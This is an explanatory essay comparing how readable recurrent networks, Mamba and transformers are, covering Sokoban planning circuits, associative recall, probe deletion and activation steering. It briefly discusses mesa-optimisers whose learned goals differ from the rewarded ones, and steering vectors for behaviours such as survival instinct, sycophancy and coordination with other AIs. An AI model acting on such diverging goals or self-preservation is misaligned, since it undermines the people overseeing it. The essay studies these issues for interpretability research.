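Once the researchers knew what the channels meant, they could interpret the weights between them. The network's layers are convolutional, so the same 3 × 3 table of weights, called a kernel, updates every square from its immediate surroundings. A single kernel therefore describes a rule that applies to every square on the board.

Some kernels respond to the picture of the board and activate path channels next to boxes and targets. Others extend these path fragments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels that let a path turn, by connecting channels for different directions, are weaker, so paths turn mainly when they can't go straight. Walls and targets add negative values that stop the extension. If a path reaches a dead end, the negative value spreads back along it through the same extension kernels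 and erases it, so an alternative path can grow. When two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the erasing step by changing the negative values at dead ends to positive ones. In one level, the network then planned a path through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change prevented a path from shrinking in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. In the short-term channels, negative values also help the network choose between competing directions.

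The account also predicted that the network would sometimes choose a longer path over a shorter one. It usually takes the shortest path because the two ends of a short path meet sooner, but nothing in the mechanism measures length. To test this, the researchers started the network with two unfinished paths in its state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each path had two squares missing, the network chose the longer one. When the longer path had three missing and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The training reward took away 0.1 points for every move, so training favoured short paths, but the network learned to prefer paths that it could complete quickly. Safety researchers use the term mesa-optimiser for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal search, and they worry that its goal may differ from the one its developers rewarded. Here the difference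 is harmless, and the researchers found it because they understood the mechanism.

A second prediction was that strengthening the kernels that maintain the state would help the network plan on large boards. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger ones its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. As a rough illustration, if each one-square extension of a plan kept 85% of the signal, 20% would remain after 10 squares and 0.15% after 40. Making the kernels 1.2 times as strong would raise 85% to 102%, so the signal would no longer fade. When the researchers multiplied these kernels by 1.2, the network solved a 40 × 40 level that it had failed before. It also solved zigzag mazes up to 25 × 25, where the limit had been 15 × 15.

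The paper's main text gives the factor for this repair as 1.4, but its appendix attributes the 40 × 40 solution to a factor of 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4. The repair also needed a small probe to choose the moves on larger boards, because the trained output layer only fits 10 × 10 boards. The probe agrees with the original output layer 77.9% of the time. Even so, fixing a known fault with a single multiplication is a demanding test of an explanation, and few interpretability results pass a comparable one.

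Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account as partial. They couldn't label 21 channels, and they can't explain when the network switches from one box to another or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan. The labels are also imprecise. A linear model that knew the board and all the later moves predicted the box-path channels with a correlation of 66%, but the combined channels with only 48%, not far above the 40% for the unlabeled channels. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because their linear model was simple.

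The main structure seems to recur across training runs. In each of four more networks trained from different random starts, an automatic method found 28 to 36 planning channels, with both short-term and long-term plans. All four networks had similar extension kernels, and most had clear competition between directions. The erasing and editing results, however, come from the original network.

### Recurrence or the grid?

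The Sokoban network has a recurrent state laid out like the game, and these two properties probably help inspection in different ways. A recurrent network applies the same kernels repeatedly, so an investigator who has read them once has read the whole search. The grid layout assigns each number to a square, which lets a person quickly see that a channel traces a path.

Bush and colleagues also trained a network with a grid but no recurrence, a ResNet with 24 blocks of convolutional layers, on the same puzzle. Using probes, they could again read a plan square by square. The plan for the boxes became more accurate until about the tenth block and the plan for the player until about the sixteenth. Editing the plan changed what the player did. These results, which the researchers call preliminary, suggest that a plan can be readable without a recurrent state. Reading the procedure might take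 more work, since every block has its own weights.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) supports the same conclusion. It studies a network that navigates mazes to reach a piece of cheese. Researchers found by eye that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the cheese's location. When they replaced the values in these channels with values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the network's behaviour changed.

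A recurrent state without a grid can be hard to understand even when it is tiny. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit unrelated to ARC Prize, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with at most 1,408 parameters. One of the recurrent networks has 432 parameters and a state of 16 numbers. It reads ten numbers and reports the position of the second largest with 95.3% accuracy.

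ARC's researchers explained part of it. Two units together keep a running maximum. If a and b are their current values and x is the next input, their update is approximately

a_new = max(0, a + b)

b_new = max(0, x − a − b)

| Input | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The sum always equals the largest input so far (or zero, if all inputs are negative). Three more units compute a running maximum minus the latest input, and two of these leave one recent position out of the maximum. Most of the other 11 units have too many strong connections to be read this way, and at the time of the release ARC could not fully explain the network.

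ARC sets a much higher standard than Taufeeque and colleagues do. An adequate explanation should let someone estimate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as they could by running it on random inputs with the same amount of computation. The largest network ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. The comparison shows that a small state with a simple update rule can still be hard to explain. It doesn't prove that the grid made the Sokoban network easier to explain, because the Sokoban account would not meet ARC's standard.

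Recurrence and a grid also don't guarantee a readable plan. Bush and colleagues trained the Sokoban design on a version of Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. They found little sign of a plan for the whole game like the one their probes had detected in Sokoban, although they could partly decode where the player would go in the next 16 moves. The grid seems to be the main reason people can read the Sokoban plans, while recurrence seems to make the procedure behind them shorter to describe.

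### Small tasks in transformers

Transformers have no grid or recurrent state, but researchers have also studied their internals on small tasks. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. Probes could recover the contents of every square from the model's activations, and editing this internal board changed the model's predictions. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes could recover the board if they labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. As Taufeeque and colleagues point out, research of this kind identifies what a network represents but not the algorithm that produces it.

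For modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, Nanda and colleagues did recover an algorithm. Their small transformer turned each number into an angle and added the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The sum is 420°, the same direction as 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them with identities such as

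cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It repeats this with several different spacings of the numbers around the circle, so that only the right answer fits them all. This explanation is more complete than the one for Sokoban, but the task has only one step, so a transformer never has to update a memory to do it.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, extended modular addition to sequences in which every number depends on the ones before it. One of their rules is

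q_t = q_{t−1} + q_{t−2} + q_{t−3} (mod 127)

so that 1, 2, 3 continues with 6, 11 and 20. Every such sequence also obeys q_t = 2q_{t−1} − q_{t−4}, which needs only two earlier numbers. High accuracy therefore can't reveal which formula a model uses. The researchers separated the two by feeding the models random numbers that follow neither. After 4, 1, 2, 3, the original rule gives 6 and the shortcut gives 2.

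For rules like this one, the models used the original formula for roughly the first prediction, then switched to the shortcut once the sequence was long enough. If a shortcut became available only much later in the sequence, they kept using the original formula. The recovered formula describes the relation between inputs and outputs, but not how the attention heads and MLPs carry out the arithmetic.

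The experiments also show how a probe can miss part of an algorithm. Models had to work out which of two rules a sequence followed. In every two-layer model, a linear probe identified the rule from the second MLP with an AUROC of at least 0.996. In one-layer models the probes did no better than chance, yet a one-layer model that Chen and colleagues tested continued sequences from both rules correctly at least 99.5% of the time. That model must have used information about the rule in a form the probes couldn't detect.

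### Beliefs about a hidden process

Researchers have directly compared recurrent networks and transformers on one kind of small task, predicting the symbols emitted by a hidden Markov model. At each step, the probability of each symbol depends on a hidden state. The best way to predict the next symbol is to track a belief, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

Suppose the state is A or B and has a 10% chance of changing before each symbol. State A emits a 1 80% of the time, and state B 30% of the time. Someone who starts undecided should be 73% confident in A after seeing a 1, 85% confident after a second 1, and back at 50% if the next symbol is a 0. A recurrent network could store this number and update it.

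With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and for some processes the possible points form a fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) recovered such a fractal from a transformer with a single linear projection. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) found essentially the same geometry in transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks. For both transformers and LSTMs, the angles between pairs of beliefs in the trained networks matched the theoretical angles with an R² between 0.99 and 1.00. Untrained networks fitted poorly, so the geometry comes from training.

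The effect extends beyond models trained on one such process. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used linear probes to decode beliefs about 40 hidden Markov models from ordinary language models that had only seen the symbols in their prompts.

However, two networks can represent the same beliefs and compute them with different algorithms. A recurrent network can update its previous belief, whereas a transformer has to compute each belief from many earlier positions in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how attention does this by moving information within the triangle of possible beliefs. A probe on the finished belief would give the same reading for both networks.

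*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) reports a sharper difference between architectures. Transformers and Mamba tracked the hidden state well, and Mamba's final layer formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. LSTMs failed, although they had more parameters than the other models. A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to contradict Riechers and colleagues, whose LSTMs learned one process throughout training and could build its update into their weights. Agarwal and colleagues made up a new process for every sequence and described it at the start, so the network had to read the rules and then apply them. An LSTM may be able to learn a fixed update but not apply one it has just read.

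### What a fair comparison would hold constant

The Sokoban network is a recurrent network on a grid, the modular addition model is a transformer with a one-step task, and the AlgZoo network is small and has no grid. Different teams studied them and judged success by different standards, so their results can't settle which design is easier to read. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that a transformer, a ResNet or an LSTM with a flat state might learn a different algorithm for Sokoban.

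A comparison on Sokoban could separate recurrence from the grid by varying each on its own:

| | State laid out like the board | State with no layout |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights at every step | The existing Sokoban network | An LSTM with a single vector |
| Different weights in each layer | A ResNet, or a transformer with one token per square | A stack of fully connected layers |

All the networks would need the same training levels, similar numbers of parameters and several training runs each. They should also solve about the same share of puzzles, because a network that plays badly may be easy to explain only because it does so little. Matching their performance could be hard because a fully connected network has to learn separately for each square what a convolution learns once, so researchers might have to use smaller boards.

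The investigators would have to spend equal time on each network and state their predictions before testing them. They could predict which move follows a particular edit, which levels the network will fail, and what a change such as the 1.2 multiplier will do. For the smallest networks, a stricter measure could be ARC's test, which is to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights.

If the networks in the left column were easier to explain whether or not they reused their weights, the main reason would be the state's grid layout. If the networks in the top row were easier to explain, that would suggest recurrence helps. The right column matters more for language models, because text has no board that the state's layout could match.

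## Is the computation where the design suggests?

Erasing the path channels showed that the Sokoban network relied on them. In a language model with an explicit state, it is harder to know where to look. If a Mamba layer's short convolution or an earlier layer performs the key computation, someone who reads only the recurrent state will see the result but not how the model computed it.

### Associative recall

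A simple memory task is a good way to test this. In associative recall, a network reads pairs of symbols, each a key and its value, and then sees one of the keys again. It has to give the value that went with that key:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C → 3

The pairs change from one text to the next, so the network can't store the answer in its weights. The natural guess is that a transformer uses attention to look up the answer and that Mamba keeps the pairs in its state.

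Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained two-layer networks of seven designs on texts with 32 pairs (*Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, 2025). To find out how each network solved the task, they used a form of activation patching called an interchange intervention. They ran the network on the original text and saved its activations. Then they replaced the key in the pair that held the answer, so that the example above would read A 2 X 3 F 9 D 1 C. No pair contains C any more, so the network can only guess. Finally, they ran the network on the corrupted text with the original activation restored at a single position, and checked whether the right answer returned.

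Restoring the activation at the input to the second layer shows what the first layer had already done. If restoring it at the position of the value (the 3) recovers the answer, the first layer had copied the key's identity onto the value, and the second layer could then search for it. This is the usual induction method in transformers. If restoring it at the final C recovers the answer, the first layer had already fetched the answer. If restoring it at the original key recovers the answer, the second layer was doing the whole lookup.

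The table shows the average probability that the largest networks (width 256) assigned to the right answer. Based is a hybrid architecture that alternates short convolutions with linear attention.

| Design | Original text | Key corrupted | Restored at the key | Restored at the value | Restored at the final symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
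| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

Attention and Based needed two layers, with the key's identity passing through the value's position, while Mamba and DeltaNet had the answer after one. When Arora and colleagues trained one-layer networks, Mamba's accuracy rose from 91.25% to 96.25%, while attention failed. The scores in the first column are too similar to reveal how differently the networks work.

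### The convolution links the pairs

A single Mamba layer stores the pairs and looks them up, which fits what the design suggests. But when Arora and colleagues removed the short convolution, Mamba failed to learn the task at all. It also failed with a convolution one token wide, which can't mix neighbouring tokens, and succeeded with a width of two.

The update rule helps explain why. At each token, a Mamba layer computes what to write from its current input. Without a convolution, the first layer's input at the 3 contains only the 3, with no sign that C came just before it. With a convolution, the input is a mixture of C and 3, so the layer can store the 3 in a way that a later C will retrieve. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* derives this for a simplified model. Written as attention, the weight that the output at position t gives to an earlier position s is

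α_{t,s} = x_{s−1}ᵀ G x_t

where G measures how similar two symbols are. The layer compares the current symbol with the one before each stored symbol. At the final C, the weight is large where the previous symbol was C, which is the position of the 3.

To see what trained networks do, Arora and colleagues repeated their intervention at the output of the convolution inside the layer. In nine of the ten Mamba networks that had learned the task to a noticeable degree, the first layer's convolution carried the key's identity past the value to the next key. In the example, the layer would store the link between C and 3 when it reads F. They had first described Mamba's method as direct retrieval, but concluded from this result that it is a kind of induction within one layer, where the convolution makes the association and the network uses the state to retrieve it.

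This delay probably isn't necessary. Networks with a convolution only two tokens wide also learned the task. That convolution can't reach from F back to C, so these networks presumably joined the key and value at the value itself.

The state still has to store the association until the network receives the question. An investigator who decoded the state could recover the pairs, as in the study of memorised pairs. But the state alone wouldn't explain how the network determines which symbols belong together.

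### Could the state do it alone?

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, trained Mamba to do associative recall without the convolution. In more than 3,000 training runs, they found that Mamba learns the task only within a narrow range of learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. At a good rate, a one-layer Mamba scored 99% with the convolution and 98% without it. A one-layer transformer scored 2% without a convolution and 99% with one.

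Arora and colleagues also tried a range of learning rates, so tuning may not explain the whole disagreement. Their texts ended with one question, while Okpekpe and Orvieto asked about several pairs in each text, which gives a network more feedback to learn from.

The most controlled comparison is by Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, who gave several kinds of recurrent layer a state of exactly 1,024 numbers and switched one component on or off at a time. The table shows the share of answers that one-layer networks got right with 32 pairs:

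| Recurrent layer | No convolution | With convolution | No convolution, best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 style | 0.151 | 0.592 | 0.172 |
| DeltaNet with decay | 0.518 | 0.983 | 0.870 |

Tuning restored most of DeltaNet's performance but barely helped the layer modelled on Mamba-2. However, Boesch and Wee wrote that layer themselves, and it learned less well than the official Mamba-2, which reached 0.867 with its convolution before any tuning. Their result therefore doesn't refute the finding of Okpekpe and Orvieto, who tested the original Mamba.

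Together, the studies suggest that the convolution makes the association much easier to learn, and that some recurrent layers can learn it without the convolution. For inspection, what a trained network does matters more than what it could have done, and the interventions show that Mamba uses the convolution when it is available.

The convolution's role also depends on the task. Arora and colleagues designed associative treecall, a harder version of associative recall, because related words in real text often aren't adjacent. In their example, "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by" should be completed with "John". For the task, a random grammar generates strings of symbols with a tree structure. Each rule of the grammar produces a group of symbols, and the last symbol in the group is the parent of the others. The network reads a string and then has to name the parent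 of one of its symbols. The distance between a symbol and its parent varies, so a fixed window of a few tokens can't reliably link them.

Mamba matched or beat every other design on this task, mostly using the same one-layer method as before. Without its convolution, it still scored 93.4% at width 256, slightly above Based's 92.2%. Restoring the activation at the value's position now brought back most of the answer, so the network had switched to the two-layer method that transformers use. The recurrence was then the only way for information to pass between tokens, so the state must have made the association as well as stored it.

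Removing a component can therefore change a network's algorithm as well as its accuracy. A developer who wanted the state to carry all communication between tokens could leave out the convolution, but the network might then fail at simple recall. The effect on accuracy varies widely between tasks. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) removed the convolution from small Mamba networks and tested them on sequences three times as long as those in training. Accuracy fell by 12.6 percentage points on tracking rearrangements of three objects and by 6.8 points on parity. It rose by 4 points on counting how deeply brackets are nested, but that change was within the range of chance.

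### Two circuits in trained language models

Two studies have found a similar division of labour in Mamba models trained on ordinary text, which matters because small networks trained on artificial symbols might not resemble language models. In one, Wang and colleagues traced induction in Mamba-130M on patterns of the form A B … A, where the right continuation is B.

To trace the prediction of B back to particular layers, they replaced the state just before the second A, in each of the 24 layers, with the state from a text in which a different symbol had followed the first A. At layer 17 (counting from 0), this lowered the logit of B by 8 to 10, whether the two As were 8 tokens apart or 128. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. A drop of 9 makes B about 8,000 times less likely relative to any token whose score hasn't changed. Layer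 20 had a weaker effect, and most other layers had almost none.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the inputs to layer 17's recurrence one position at a time. Changing the input at the token after B lowered the logit by 9 to 17, while changing it at A or B made almost no difference. Before the convolution, the inputs at A and B both mattered. The convolution had combined them and placed the result at the token after B, the same delay seen in the small recall networks. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "off by one" and say they don't know why it forms.

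Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the same shift in a more natural task, the one in which Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to the third friend. They studied Mamba-370M, which has 48 layers and answers about 96% of these prompts correctly. Replacing the input to a single layer with the input from a corrupted prompt had the largest effects at layers 0 and 39. They then blocked every layer from passing relevant information between tokens and unblocked the layers one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy returned to about 90%. They always unblocked layer 39 first. Layer 0 was needed in only 18% of cases, so it probably works mainly on each token separately.

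The convolution in layer 39 moves each name one position forward. To show this, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso corrupted its connections separately, according to how many tokens back each one reaches. The connection that mattered was the one reaching back a single token, at the position after the name. (In this model, the weights for the token three positions back are all zero, probably because of a bug in the training code.)

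They could also overwrite the names. They collected the inputs to layer 39's recurrence at the token after each name and averaged them over 50 to 100 prompts. To change "John" to "Mary", they subtracted the average for the old name and added the average for the new one:

x_new = x − mean(John) + mean(Mary)

The model then ranked the new answer higher more than 95% of the time. This means that the names have a simple, additive form where they enter the state. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso corrupted the state itself anywhere between the token after the name and the end of the prompt, the answer changed. So the state holds the names where and for as long as the design would suggest.

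Part of the task happens outside layer 39. Its convolution reaches only two tokens back, so it cannot distinguish a repeated name from a new one. Yet averages from the three names in the first sentence, which were interchangeable, did not work well for the names in the second sentence, which are repeats. Some earlier layer must have marked the repeats, which is the main logical step in finding the friend who is left over. Layer 15 is a candidate because it appeared in every minimal set of layers, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso left it for future work. They also examined the step size Δ_t in layer 39 to see when the layer added or removed information, but did not find this very insightful.

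The one-position shift complicates the interpretation of other studies. A researcher who reads layer 39's state at the name's own token will not find the name there yet, and might wrongly conclude that the state doesn't represent it. In their knockout experiments, Endy and colleagues blocked the subject and the relation of a factual prompt separately. If a Mamba layer writes the end of "Beats Music" at the word "is", blocking the subject's tokens leaves some information about the subject intact, and blocking the relation's tokens removes that information. This could explain some of the differences they found between Mamba and GPT-2, although nobody seems to have checked.

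Finding one layer that matters also doesn't prove that it is the only place where the work could happen. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) criticises the practice of labelling the units that respond most strongly to a probe as "the" circuit. It examines how Mamba models assign unusually large step sizes to tokens that mark boundaries, such as line breaks, and finds that more than one set of components in Mamba-2 can appear to be the cause. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also found redundancy in Mamba-370M, where they could remove about half of the layers, one after another, with little effect on the task. They found the same in GPT-2 Small, so this redundancy is not specific to recurrent models.

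In a hybrid, attention might do much of the computation, even if an investigator chose the model for its readable recurrent state. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) studied Hymba and Zamba2, two hybrids with more than a billion parameters each, by strengthening the outputs that seem to carry information about which task the prompt's examples demonstrate. On questions about stored knowledge, strengthening these outputs in the attention heads improved performance substantially, while strengthening them in the recurrent Mamba parts helped only marginally. On questions about a given text, strengthening the Mamba outputs made both hybrids worse. The test put the Mamba parts at a disadvantage, because the method was developed for attention heads and, in Hymba, had to treat the whole Mamba part of a layer as one head.

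### Removing what a probe finds

Many claims about readability rest on probes, and researchers often check whether a model uses what a probe has found by deleting it. If the probe reads the direction w, a vector of length one, they remove that direction from the activation h,

h′ = h − (h · w) w

and measure how much worse the model does. A large drop supposedly shows that the model needed the information, and no drop that it didn't.

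Jiang shows that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion doesn't remove the information. Suppose a network stores the same yes-or-no answer twice, so that h = (1, 1) for yes and (−1, −1) for no. A probe that reads only the first number stops working when a researcher sets that number to zero, but a new probe can read the second. The model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first number and doesn't change if it uses the second, even though the answer is still stored in both cases.

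In real networks, a new probe can often recover the same information after the direction used by the first probe is deleted. Jiang tested this on small transformers, Mamba models and older recurrent networks trained on parity, rearrangements of three objects and the depth of nested brackets. In 58 of 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the first's. In a Mamba network trained on parity, accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% after.

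A better test, which other researchers had developed earlier, repeats the deletion. It trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another, and continues until no linear probe does better than chance. Removing all these directions from the running model then shows whether it can do without them. Jiang reports the damage as a share of the accuracy the model had to lose:

relative drop = (normal accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (normal accuracy − chance)

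Chance on parity is 50%, so a model that falls from 99% to 64% has a relative drop of 0.71. Removing many directions is harmful in itself, so each test also needs a control that removes the same number of random ones. The table gives the results on parity for two pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned four times each:

| | Pythia-160M | Mamba-130M |
|---|---|---|
| Relative drop after removing one direction | 0.036 | 0.0002 |
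| Relative drop after removing up to 256 | 0.71 ± 0.35 | 0.89 ± 0.19 |
| Relative drop after removing random directions | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| Accuracy of a new probe, before removal | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Accuracy of a new probe, after removal | 53.8% | 63.5% |

Both models lose most of their ability when the researcher removes the information more thoroughly than in the first row, where removing it makes almost no difference, especially to Mamba. Even the more thorough removal was incomplete, because a new probe could still do better than chance afterwards, most clearly in Mamba. Removing all of the information might therefore reduce the models' ability further. The difference between the two models is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it doesn't show that Mamba depends more on what a probe can read.

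The test works less well on nested brackets, where removing even 256 random directions lowered Pythia's relative accuracy by 0.42, because 256 is a third of the model's width. The test also covers only information that a linear probe can read. In one small Mamba network, Jiang removed 23 directions, until a new probe performed at chance, but the network still solved parity as well as before.

### Comparing the same thing in both designs

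Even a well-designed test can mislead if it measures different quantities in the two architectures. Jiang compares the residual stream after each layer. In a standard implementation of Mamba, each layer returns its own output and the residual stream from before that output was added. The residual stream after the layer is their sum, so a researcher who saves only the returned residual stream gets the value from one layer earlier. The error is 31% of the size of the true vector in the middle of the model and more than 90% at either end. Pythia has a different problem, because the last of the activations the software returns has already gone through a final rescaling step.

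Fitting a probe to one quantity and deleting its direction from another can produce a false difference between architectures. In an earlier analysis that did this, no single layer of the pretrained Mamba appeared sensitive to the deletion on the bracket task. When Jiang used the same quantity for both steps, deleting one direction at layer 19 of Mamba-130M caused a relative drop of 0.46, compared with 0.30 at Pythia's most sensitive layer.

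The corrected results also show that the easiest layer to read can differ from the one where interference does the most harm. Mamba's probe was most accurate at the last layer, 23, where it reached 99.0%, but deleting its direction there caused a drop of less than 0.01. In Pythia, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but the damage was greatest at layer 7. A developer might therefore need to monitor one layer and edit another.

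The layer at which information becomes readable depends on the task as much as on the architecture. The next table gives probe accuracy in four-layer networks, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Task | Network | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Mamba | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Parity | Transformer | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Rearranging three objects | Mamba | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
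| Rearranging three objects | Transformer | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Depth of nested brackets | Mamba | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Depth of nested brackets | Transformer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On parity, transformers seemed to make information readable earlier than networks with an explicit state, but on rearrangements they seemed to do so later. Individual training runs also differed a lot, with the four transformers' scores on parity ranging from 0.27 to 0.95 at layer 2. The gap is clearer in the larger models, where probes for bracket depth in real Python code came within a point of their best accuracy 55% of the way through Pythia and 83% of the way through Mamba. Jiang looked for a general rule behind such patterns by predicting the results on three new tasks in advance, but none of the predictions held for both architectures.

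A claim that one architecture is more readable therefore needs to specify a variable, a place in the network and a task. For recurrent models, the place matters most. Jiang's probes also read the residual stream, so they don't test the explicit state itself. The name-swapping experiment comes closer to testing it, because it changes what enters the state, but it covers only one layer of one model.

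A fair comparison also needs two models that are equally good at the task. In one of Jiang's experiments with models of 1.4 billion parameters, a probe for the type of the innermost open bracket scored close to chance in Pythia and 0.81 in Mamba, the recurrent model, but the two had not learned the task equally well. When Jiang probed each model as it first reached a set accuracy, the probe scored 0.84 in Pythia and 0.85 in Mamba. At the end of training, it scored 0.86 and 0.87.

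## Does an explicit state make a model easier to steer?

Two models that are equally easy to read may not be equally easy to change. A recurrent layer carries all its information about earlier inputs in a state of fixed size, so editing that state should affect whatever the layer does next. Some researchers therefore expected recurrent models to be easier to control than transformers. Engineers use "control" to mean driving a system into any state through its inputs, while interpretability researchers use it to mean changing a model's behaviour predictably by editing its activations.

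### Driving a state with inputs

Control theory gives an exact answer to the engineer's question for a linear system with n state entries:

h_t = A h_{t−1} + B u_t

Suitable inputs u can take the state from any point to any other if and only if the columns of the matrix

[B, AB, A²B, …, A^{n−1}B]

span all n dimensions, in which case the matrix has rank n.

Suppose a state has two entries that receive the same input and keep 90% and 50% of their values at each step. The inputs 2.5 and then −1.25 take the state from (0, 0) to (1, 0). If both entries kept 90%, they would always be equal when started from zero, and no input could separate them. If they kept 90% and 89%, the rank condition would still hold, but reaching (1, 0) in two steps would require inputs of 100 and −89.

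A Mamba channel with constant coefficients would generally pass this test, because the 16 entries of its state decay at different rates. But we can learn little from this about a language model's behaviour, because the coefficients in a real Mamba layer change with the input. Users also can't choose u freely, since they supply tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the layers below turn each token into inputs for thousands of channels at once. Even if users could reach every state, they couldn't tell from the rank condition which states lead to honest answers. Full controllability through the prompt might even be undesirable, because an attacker could then put the model into any state too.

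Some researchers therefore apply the engineer's question to a model's outputs. *GenCtrl* (2026) presents an algorithm that samples a model's responses to estimate, with probabilistic guarantees, which outputs a user can reach. In an experiment in *Controllable AI* (2026), users tried to control how formal Gemma3-4B's text was. They could correct the model but not show it examples. After five turns, the method still classed most of the range of formality as unreachable. These methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work the same way whether or not it has an explicit state.

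### Steering with average differences

Paulo and colleagues tested the interpreter's kind of control on recurrent models, expecting the compressed state to make them easier to steer than transformers. They made each steering vector by averaging, over multiple-choice questions, the difference in activations between an answer that showed a behaviour and one that didn't. One question asked whether the model consents to a change in how it speaks. The seven behaviours were coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction), hallucination, preferring immediate rewards, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal.

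The closest comparison was between Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, the transformer from the quirky-model experiment. The researchers had fine-tuned both on the same chat data. The largest change steering made to the probability of the chosen behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and about 0.2 in the transformer (for hallucination). Steering had little effect on sycophancy or refusal in either model. These figures come from whichever layer responded most, so someone who had to choose a layer in advance could get a smaller effect.

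Among the larger models, steering changed some behaviours less in RWKV-v5 7B than in Llama 2 7B, but its effect was more consistent across RWKV's layers. In Llama 2, increasing the strength of the steering could reverse its effect. A weaker response may be more useful if it is more predictable. However, the two models had different training data, so the architecture may not be the cause.

Paulo and colleagues also steered both Mamba and RWKV by adding the average difference in the recurrent state to that state. Combining this with ordinary activation steering had only a slightly larger effect than activation steering alone, except for survival instinct in Mamba, where the effect was slightly smaller.

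They suggest that activation steering already changes the state. This makes sense because the state accumulates what the layer writes at each token, so repeated activation edits can add up to a large change. Suppose a state entry keeps 90% of its value at each token. If a researcher adds 1 to it once, about 0.35 of that remains ten tokens later. If an activation edit instead causes the layer to write an extra 1 at each of ten tokens, the total reaches about 6.5.

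One practical advantage of editing the state is that a single edit can influence a whole response. The researchers asked RWKV for a story about dogs and added a vector to the state just before it replied. A vector made by contrasting "Use French" with "Write in English" produced a story in French, and one contrasting hate with love produced a story about sullen, unfriendly dogs. These are selected examples, but they show that the state can carry an instruction forward without further intervention.

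The hypothesis was only partly correct. The state provided another place to steer the model, but the recurrent model was no easier to steer than the transformer in the matched comparison.

### Replacing one word with another

The most detailed recent comparison is *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026). It covers three generations of Mamba, the transformer Pythia-2.8B, and Nemotron-3.5, a hybrid that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Wang and Reid used the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change at one place in the network affects the vector from which the model predicts words, averaged over 1,000 texts. This gives every word a direction at that place, and they calculated these directions for both the residual stream and the recurrent state.

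In one task, the prompt asked for a member of a category, and the researchers tried to replace the model's answer with another. Mamba-1 named Canada when asked for a country, for example, and the edit was meant to produce Brazil. If a is the direction for the old word and b the direction for the new one, both of length one, the usual edit is

x_new = x + (x · a)(b − a)

This works badly when x · a is negative, because it then pushes the activation away from the new word. If a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and x = (−2, 1), the result is (0, −1), so the component along b falls from 1 to −1. Wang and Reid therefore replaced x · a with its absolute value. Their "guarded" edit gives (−4, 3), which raises the component along b to 3.

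The table shows how often the new word entered the model's five most likely next words, having started outside the top ten:

| Model | Usual edit, residual stream | Usual edit, state | Guarded edit, residual stream | Guarded edit, state | Guarded edit, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 100% | 7% | 93% | 65% | 96% |
| Mamba-2 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 77% | 99% |
| Mamba-3 | 96% | 16% | 98% | 91% | 93% |
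| Nemotron-3.5 | 95% | 1% | 97% | 79% | 100% |
| Pythia | 100% | – | 75% | – | – |

Editing the state alone can clearly change what a model writes. Random edits of the same size almost never worked. But editing the residual stream worked better in all four models with a recurrent state, even though the state edits covered every token of the prompt and many layers in the middle of the network.

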